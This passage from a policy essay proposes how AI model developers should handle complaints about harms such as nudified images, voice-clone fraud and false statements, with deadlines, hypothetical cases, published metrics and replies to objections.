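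Elena can also complain to a national authority under Article 85 of the AI Act, as can anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act. The authority must take her complaint into account in its supervision, but it doesn't have to decide her case. The ban doesn't cover her former colleague if he used the nudifier privately, because the Act's rules for users apply only to professional use. Any case against him would have to be brought under criminal law.

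The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models includes a complaint procedure for copyright owners. Signatories to its copyright chapter must name a contact point, accept electronic complaints and handle them within a reasonable time. The school's photographer could use this procedure to object to the use of the portrait in training, but Elena could not use it to object to the fake. In 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign the code.

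The day after the ban started, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge a law, but the sites had more than four months' notice. The Commission has begun with companies it can reach more easily, asking Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps off their platforms (Benton, 2026, *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect*). Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another prohibition when it had not finished enforcing its existing rules against X. Her criticism is fair about X, but the risk assessments that X neglected would never have applied to a small nudifier site.

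## An adequate complaint and escalation process for model developers

The best-known standard for corporate complaint mechanisms is the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (Ruggie, 2011), which sets out what governments and companies should do for people harmed by business activity. The Principles are not legally binding. Under Principle 29, companies should run or join a complaint mechanism for anyone they may harm, which for a model developer includes people who have never used its products. Principle 31 lists eight criteria for judging whether the mechanism works.

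### Eight criteria, made checkable

The criteria grew out of five pilot projects, according to Shift's *Piloting Principles for Effective Company-Stakeholder Grievance Mechanisms* (2011). Words like "legitimate" and "equitable" are vague enough that almost any company can claim to meet them. The middle column below summarizes the text in Shift's *Pillar 3*, which includes the official commentary. The right-hand column proposes tests an auditor could run at a developer.

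| Criterion | What it asks for | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People trust the process, and someone answers for its fairness | Nobody who decides complaints reports to a product team, and an outside body can overrule them |
| Accessible | Affected people know about it and get help with obstacles | Nine in ten people without an account can find and complete the form on a phone in ten minutes |
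| Predictable | A known procedure with a time frame for each stage | The company publishes every deadline and meets it in 95% of cases |
| Equitable | Fair access to information and advice | Every rejection explains what evidence was missing and links to free, independent help |
| Transparent | The parties hear about progress, and the public can see results | Each case has a status page, and figures appear twice a year |
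| Rights-compatible | Outcomes respect human rights | Nobody has to give up the right to sue, and users can contest restrictions |
| Continuous learning | Complaints lead to changes that prevent harm | Every upheld complaint becomes a test for the next model version |
| Based on dialogue | The company consults the people the process is for | Victims, helplines and sex workers try the form before launch, and the company publishes what it changed |

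Most current channels would fail on predictability alone, since five of the seven companies with published complaint routes had no known deadline. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), an interview study of people who use AI companions, quotes a participant who said OpenAI had ignored their formal disability complaint against the company for over a month. This is one person's account, but OpenAI had published nothing that would have told the participant when to expect an answer.

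The criteria mostly concern procedure. A United Nations report on remedies notes that the Guiding Principles list criteria for complaint mechanisms but leave important questions about the remedy itself unanswered. A developer could answer Elena politely and on time while its model kept generating fake nude images of her. The process therefore needs a ninth test that measures how often the harm recurs after the company says it has fixed the problem.

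The commentary also says that a company can't legitimately be the subject of a complaint and decide the outcome alone. The company should try to reach an agreement with the complainant, and if a ruling is needed, an independent third party should make it. No developer's published process seems to meet this demand.

### Ombudsmen, complaints officers and incident forms

Several organizations have proposed an ombudsman for AI, an independent official who resolves complaints outside court. Route Fifty's *Make AI accountable by adding redress tools, researchers say* (2022) describes a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, that called for one, along with a right to complain to a government agency or sue. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) recommended that Britain explore the idea, partly because regulators would learn from complaints what is going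 wrong. In Russia, a deputy speaker of the lower house proposed a commissioner who would take complaints about AI decisions and inaccurate information, help settle disputes before trial and advise government bodies, according to www1.ru (2026).

The proposals differ most in the power they would give the ombudsman. In its *Submission to the Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Discussion Paper*, the Australian consumer group CHOICE calls for a digital ombudsman who can "determine complaints", including those about harm by AI systems. If the ombudsman could only recommend, Elena would be in about the same position as people who use the EU's out-of-court bodies now, with a ruling that the platform may ignore.

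The British government said it had no current plans to consider a data protection ombudsman, in an answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection*. It pointed to a new law that makes organizations respond to data protection complaints themselves. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) counts at least 13 British regulators with some responsibility for AI and none dedicated to it. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a single AI regulator and for routes to redress in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The regulator would be able to take systems off the market, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026).

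A complaints officer inside the company would be much easier to introduce. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) suggests that development teams appoint a Complaint Oversight Officer and let people complain directly to the provider. The idea is useful, but an officer who belongs to the team that built the product would fail the legitimacy test above.

Incident reporting has a different purpose from complaint handling. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and the number of required fields ranged from 4 to 20. After consulting 49 experts at 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they built a form with six required fields that can send one report to many developers, security agencies and databases at once.

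This helps developers learn about a flaw, but it doesn't entitle the person who reports it to a decision or a remedy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that accountability requires a remedy. A bill in North Carolina has the same gap. According to *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), it would require developers to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general but contains no procedure for individual complaints.

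### A ten-stage process

This section proposes a process that no developer is known to run. It combines a shared form like FLARE-AI's, a complaints officer who reports to the company's board, and an outside body that can make binding decisions. The deadlines in the table apply to intimate images, the most urgent category, and run from the complaint unless the table gives another starting point.

| Stage | Owner | Deadline | If the owner misses it |
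|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intake | Complaints officer | Form open at all hours | The outside body takes complaints itself and bills the company |
| 2. Case number | Automatic | Immediately | The clock runs from the complainant's own record of sending the form |
| 3. Triage | On-call reviewer | 30 minutes | The case counts as most urgent |
| 4. Provisional restriction | On-call reviewer, or automatic | 1 hour | The restriction starts without review |
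| 5. Investigation | Investigator with access to logs | 18 hours | The company can't reject the complaint because evidence is missing |
| 6. Decision with reasons | Senior reviewer | 24 hours | The restriction stays, and the case goes to the outside body |
| 7. Remedy | Named engineering manager | 24 hours after the decision | The company pays the complainant a fixed sum per day |
| 8. Appeal | A reviewer new to the case | 2 days after the appeal | The case goes to the outside body |
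| 9. Outside ruling | Independent body | Interim order in 2 days, ruling in 30 | Interim measures stay, and the regulator reviews the body |
| 10. Report to the regulator | Complaints officer | Every three months; 24 hours for a widespread failure | The regulator can investigate and fine the company |

Most of these consequences take effect without proof that the developer acted badly. Appeals Centre Europe already does something similar when it rules for a user because the platform did not send the content. But a default should bind only the developer. Its missed deadline does not justify closing the account of a user who may have done nothing wrong.

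#### Intake and triage

Elena doesn't know which developer's model made the picture, and under this process she doesn't need to. The shared form computes a hash of her source photo and sends it to every participating developer. Each developer compares it with the hashes of photos that users have uploaded, and the one that finds a match takes the case. If none finds a match, Elena learns this within hours, and the picture may have come from an open-weight model, a developer outside the scheme or a different photo.

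The complaint form must work for people without an account. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), which analyzed real incidents, notes that many of the harms affect people who do not interact with the systems. The form would have four required fields: what happened, where the content is or who saw it, a statement that the complainant is the person affected or acts for them, and contact details.

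Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and how the user reached the model. A security researcher can supply most of that, but Elena can't, so the developer has to look it up in its logs.

She immediately receives a case number and a link to a helpline. The FTC (2026) already suggests that platforms issue case numbers. Branum thinks that a helpline link right after submitting a report could make a profound difference to a person in crisis.

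A reviewer then assigns the complaint to a category and checks whether the harm is getting worse, for example because someone is making new pictures or asking for money. If the reviewer is unsure, the shorter deadline applies. A threat of violence also moves a case to the shortest deadline, whatever its category.

#### Restriction and investigation

Restricting first and checking later is even safer for a developer than for a host. A host that wrongly hides a post cuts people off from something lawful, but hardly anyone notices if a developer wrongly refuses to edit one photo for a day. For intimate images, the developer can therefore block the source photo automatically.

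Automatic blocks would be dangerous for other kinds of content. A politician could stop satirical pictures for a day by filling in a form, and do it again the next day. A reviewer should have to approve any restriction on nonsexual images of public figures, and should do so only when there are signs of fraud.

The investigator saves the prompt, source photo, outputs and account data before anyone suspends the account, because a suspended user may start deleting evidence elsewhere. Every log search needs a case number, and the complaints officer checks a sample of the searches. Without these controls, an employee could use the same search tool to look for a complainant's pictures out of curiosity.

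#### Decision, remedy and appeal

Elena learns from the decision whether the model made the picture, what the company has done and what it could not establish. She also learns whether other pictures of her exist, but only if she has said she wants to know.

If the developer finds a match, it should give Elena a signed statement confirming that its model generated the picture from her school portrait. This takes almost no effort and would settle questions that a host, a search engine or a judge might otherwise spend days on. The statement should not name the user. Elena would still need a court order to get the name, but the developer would have kept the records.

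The remedy can include a lasting block, action against the user and the app, and removal requests that the developer sends to hosts with the complainant's authorization. The commentary on the Guiding Principles also lists apologies and compensation. A developer may be reluctant to offer either while a lawsuit is possible, so the outside body should be able to award a modest sum without ruling on legal liability.

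Both Elena and the user can appeal to a reviewer who had no part in the first decision. Companies seldom explain how appeals work for AI content. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found only two social media platforms, Reddit and X, that described appeals when discussing moderation of AI content, and neither explained how it handles such appeals.

#### The outside body and the regulator

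The outside body needs power over the developer, preferably from a statute. Until such a statute exists, developers could agree by contract to obey the body's rulings. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service is a good model. Its final decision binds the company if the customer accepts it, and a customer who rejects it can still go to court.

Handling complaints one at a time is a poor way to deal with a fault that affects thousands of people at once. The process therefore needs a rule that once ten complaints about the same feature have been upheld within 24 hours, the company switches the feature off and tells the regulator. The number ten is arbitrary, and a small service might need a lower one.

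If such a rule had led xAI to switch off the Grok feature after two days, it would have prevented about 2.5 million of the 3 million sexualized images in the CCDH's estimate, assuming a constant rate.

### Three clocks

| | Intimate images | Impersonation and fraud | False statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional restriction | 1 hour | 4 hours | 3 days |
| Decision with reasons | 24 hours | 3 days | 14 days |
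| Internal appeal | 2 days | 5 days | 14 days |
| Outside ruling | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |

**Intimate images.** The automatic block needs to be fast because a user can make another fake within minutes, and one hour is realistic because the block needs no human judgment. The decision can take longer because people have to examine logs and contact hosts. It should come within a day, because removal lost much of its effect after that long in the simulation by Truong and colleagues. Large social networks made most of their removals under Germany's NetzDG within 24 hours, but nobody appears to have published comparable figures for developers.

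The category should include pictures of people in underwear or bikinis. The US Act probably leaves them out, but a developer can block them as easily as it can block nudes.

**Impersonation and fraud.** A caller with a cloned voice can take a parent's money in one conversation, so speed matters here too. The four-hour limit leaves time for human review, which is needed because the voice may be licensed or the clip may be parody. The reviewer can then suspend only that voice profile, and the user has three days to prove consent. There seem to be no good measurements of how quickly voice clone scams reach new victims, so the four-hour and three-day limits rest more on judgment than on data. If someone is asking for money at that moment, the one-hour limit should apply.

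**False statements.** A reviewer may need to read court records or a letter from Elena's former school, and a hasty block could hide a true accusation. The fourteen-day limit is about half the month that European data protection law allows. Within three days, the developer should add an interim filter for outputs that combine her name with the accusation. In Starbuck's lawsuit against Google, the last disputed statement appeared 66 days after the second letter, so even a slow filter could have stopped it.

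The developer also has to show that a correction works. If none of 300 test answers repeats the claim, that is good evidence that the model repeats it less than 1% of the time for the questions tested. At a rate of 1%, a result like this would occur only about 5% of the time. The developer should word the test questions in many different ways and repeat the test with every new model version.

### When the picture shows a child

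The form's first question is whether the person shown is, or looks, under 18. If the answer is yes, the form disables all uploads, because even a victim who submits such an image as evidence may be breaking the law. Only one of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues examined gave any guidance on this. FLARE-AI includes the same question and, if the answer is yes, directs people to the authorities instead of accepting the report.

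When a complaint concerns a sexual image of a child generated from a real photo, the developer should refer the complainant to the authorities but keep the case open. It should provide links to the police, a national hotline such as the IWF in Britain or NCMEC's CyberTipline in the United States, and NCMEC's Take It Down service, which hashes the image on the complainant's own device. The developer can also block the original photo. This is usually an ordinary picture of a clothed child, so the complainant only needs to supply a link to it or a hash made on their phone.

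The developer then searches its own logs. If it finds apparent child abuse material, trained staff preserve it as the law requires and report it. US law requires online providers to send such reports to NCMEC. The child or parent still gets a case number, a decision and the right to appeal, so that the family keeps its claim against the developer even when the harm is too serious for the ordinary complaint form.

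### Elena's complaint, hour by hour

Suppose that this process existed when Elena learned of the picture at eight on Thursday evening, and that the nudifier ran on a participating developer's model.

| Time | Hours since complaint | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, 8:00 p.m. | 0 | Elena submits the shared form with links to the post, the forum page and her school portrait. She gets a case number. |
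| 8:05 p.m. | 0.1 | Every participating developer receives the portrait's hash and automatically stops editing that photo. |
| 8:25 p.m. | 0.4 | One developer finds three uploads of the portrait, two from Monday and one from Wednesday, all through the nudifier's access key. Its reviewer takes the case. |
| 9:00 p.m. | 1 | The developer saves its records, blocks nude output for the nudifier and tells the operator to preserve its customer data. |
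| 9:30 p.m. | 1.5 | An investigator confirms that one output matches the post. With Elena's permission, the developer writes to the social network, the forum and the search engine, and attaches a statement of origin. |
| Friday, 9:00 a.m. | 13 | The nudifier's operator has not replied, so the developer closes its access. |
| 2:00 p.m. | 18 | Elena receives the decision. She had asked to know about other pictures, and learns that there are two. |
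| 5:00 p.m. | 21 | The forum replies that it does not remove posts. |
| Saturday, 2:00 p.m. | 42 | The social network deletes the post. |
| 9:30 p.m. | 49.5 | The forum's 48 hours are over. A caseworker writes to its server company and helps Elena report the forum to the FTC. |

The developer keeps the nudifier's access open overnight but blocks its nude output. This immediately stops the harm to other people and leaves the operator a reason to cooperate. The operator may delete its records anyway, which would erase the link to her former colleague.

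On Sunday, Elena asks the developer to block her face in all sexual edits, because her former colleague could easily find another photo. The developer refuses, saying that it would have to scan every user's pictures for her face. She appeals, and a new reviewer upholds the refusal on Tuesday. The outside body then issues a 30-day interim order requiring the developer to compare her face only with photos in requests that its filters already flag as sexual. This limits the scanning, and the body can use the results in its final ruling.

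The forum page may stay online indefinitely, because the outside body has no authority over the forum and the FTC may do nothing. If the search engine accepts the request, parents will at least stop finding the page when they search for Elena's name. The process also can't make up for the 71 hours that passed before she knew about the picture.

### A complaint that proves false

Dana, also invented, sells erotic pictures of herself and uses the same developer's model to change the backgrounds. A former partner submits the complaint form in her name and links to one of her photos. The automatic block begins within minutes, and the logs contain dozens of matching uploads, as they would if the complaint were genuine.

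The developer must not write to any host at this point. The uploads come from a paid account whose holder, Dana, verified her identity with a selfie and appears to be the woman in the pictures. The reviewer therefore asks both sides for more information. Dana takes a new selfie within the hour. The complainant does not answer, and after 12 hours the reviewer lifts the block and rejects the complaint.

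Dana has lost half a day's work on one photo, and no published picture has been removed. The developer keeps the contact details from the complaint and will require proof of identity for any later complaint from the same address before it writes to a host. It also tells Dana that someone impersonated her, in case she wants to go to the police.

The outcome would be worse if Dana had an unverified account. The developer might ask hosts to remove her own pictures, and she would have to appeal to the developer and to every host. Each request should therefore identify the case and its reviewer, so that the developer can withdraw them all at once.

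### Figures to publish

Pfefferkorn's list for platforms is a good basis, but a developer should add figures on whether the harm stopped. Twice a year it should publish, separately for the three categories:

- complaints received, and how many came from people without an account
- the median and 95th-percentile times to restriction, decision and remedy
- complaints upheld, rejected and still open
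- decisions reversed on appeal and by the outside body, separately for complainants and users
- repeat harm, the share of upheld complainants whom the model harmed again within 90 days of the remedy
- complaints proven false
- outside rulings that the company carried out late or not at all

The 95th percentile is the time within which 95% of cases finish. Suppose that a developer decides 600 of 1,000 complaints in 1 hour, 340 in 20 hours and the remaining 60 in 10 days. The median is 1 hour and the mean is

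(600 × 1 + 340 × 20 + 60 × 240) / 1,000 = 21.8 hours

Both are within the 24-hour limit, although 60 people waited ten days. The 95th percentile, 240 hours, shows this delay. Developers must include complaints that are still open, using their current age.

The figure for repeat harm is the most important and the easiest to understate, because the developer may miss a fake made from a new photo unless the victim reports it. An auditor could test the developer's blocks by trying to get around those set up for volunteers who have agreed to the use of their pictures.

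### Objections

#### Cost to small developers

Somebody has to be on call day and night to meet a one-hour deadline. A week has 168 hours, so covering it takes at least five people working 40 hours each, which a startup with ten employees can't staff. But the startup can automate the one-hour block and share on-call reviewers with other small companies through the common form. The commentary on the Guiding Principles also allows mechanisms to differ with a company's size and resources.

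The cost of the complaint process should depend on the product as well as the company's size. A developer whose model only writes text has no nude images to block and would mostly have to meet the 14-day deadline. It is reasonable to ask a company to remove a feature that lets strangers edit photos of real people if the company can't afford to respond to misuse.

#### The privacy of logs

The process works only if developers keep records of what people upload and generate, which intrudes on the privacy of many people, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. Keeping hashes instead of pictures reduces the intrusion. But a PDQ hash takes up only 32 bytes, so a billion would fit in 32 gigabytes, and storage is cheap enough that developers may be tempted to keep everything.

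But a government could still use a hash log to identify people. It could compute the hash of a protest poster, for example, and demand the account of everyone who uploaded the poster. Developers should therefore keep long-term hashes only for requests that their filters flag as a sexual edit of a real person, and delete them after a year. If the filter misses such a request, though, the evidence will be deleted with the ordinary logs. Developers don't need chat logs to check complaints about false statements, because they can put the complainant's question to the model again.

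#### Too many complaints, and dishonest ones

AI makes it easy to write long complaints. Regulation Tomorrow (2026), a legal blog, reports that in a small sample at Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, AI probably contributed to up to 35% of responses to initial assessments. AI made some of these responses clearer, but caseworkers spent disproportionately long checking others. LiveNews.co.nz's *Ombudsman’s office releases new guidance on official information* (2026) reports that New Zealand's Ombudsman is also seeing more complaints that appear AI-generated.

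A short form with links and fixed questions would help, because it leaves little room for long complaints that cite invented case law. Developers should not ban AI-written complaints, since victims who can't face describing the abuse may need the help. Someone could also use AI to submit thousands of false complaints, triggering automatic blocks on thousands of photos. Developers should therefore limit how many blocks a single contact can trigger, but let helplines exceed the limit.

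#### Who pays the outside body

If developers fund the body that judges them, it may hesitate to rule against them. The risk is greatest if each company can choose among several bodies and leave one it finds too strict. A regulator should collect the funding as a levy on all developers above a certain size, and the body's members should serve fixed terms. Fees for individual cases should not depend on who wins.

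A complaints body funded by industry can still rule against companies. Appeals Centre Europe received its start-up grant from a trust that Meta had funded, yet it disagreed with platforms in 59% of the cases in which it saw the content. A body that charges companies for each case may have a reason to please complainants, because more complaints bring in more fees. A fixed budget would reduce the incentive to favor either side, but the body might then work too slowly when complaints increase.

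#### Open-weight models

Developers cannot carry out most of the ten stages for a model that people run on their own computers. The duty to run the process should therefore fall on whoever offers the model as a service, including a nudifier that runs it on rented servers. Many nudifiers will ignore that duty, so their victims will have to turn to regulators, server companies and the police.

A developer that has released an image model's weights should still accept complaints about the model and publish how many it could not resolve because it no longer controls the model. Publishing this number would not help the people who complained, but the developer would have to defend the number before releasing the weights of a more capable image model.
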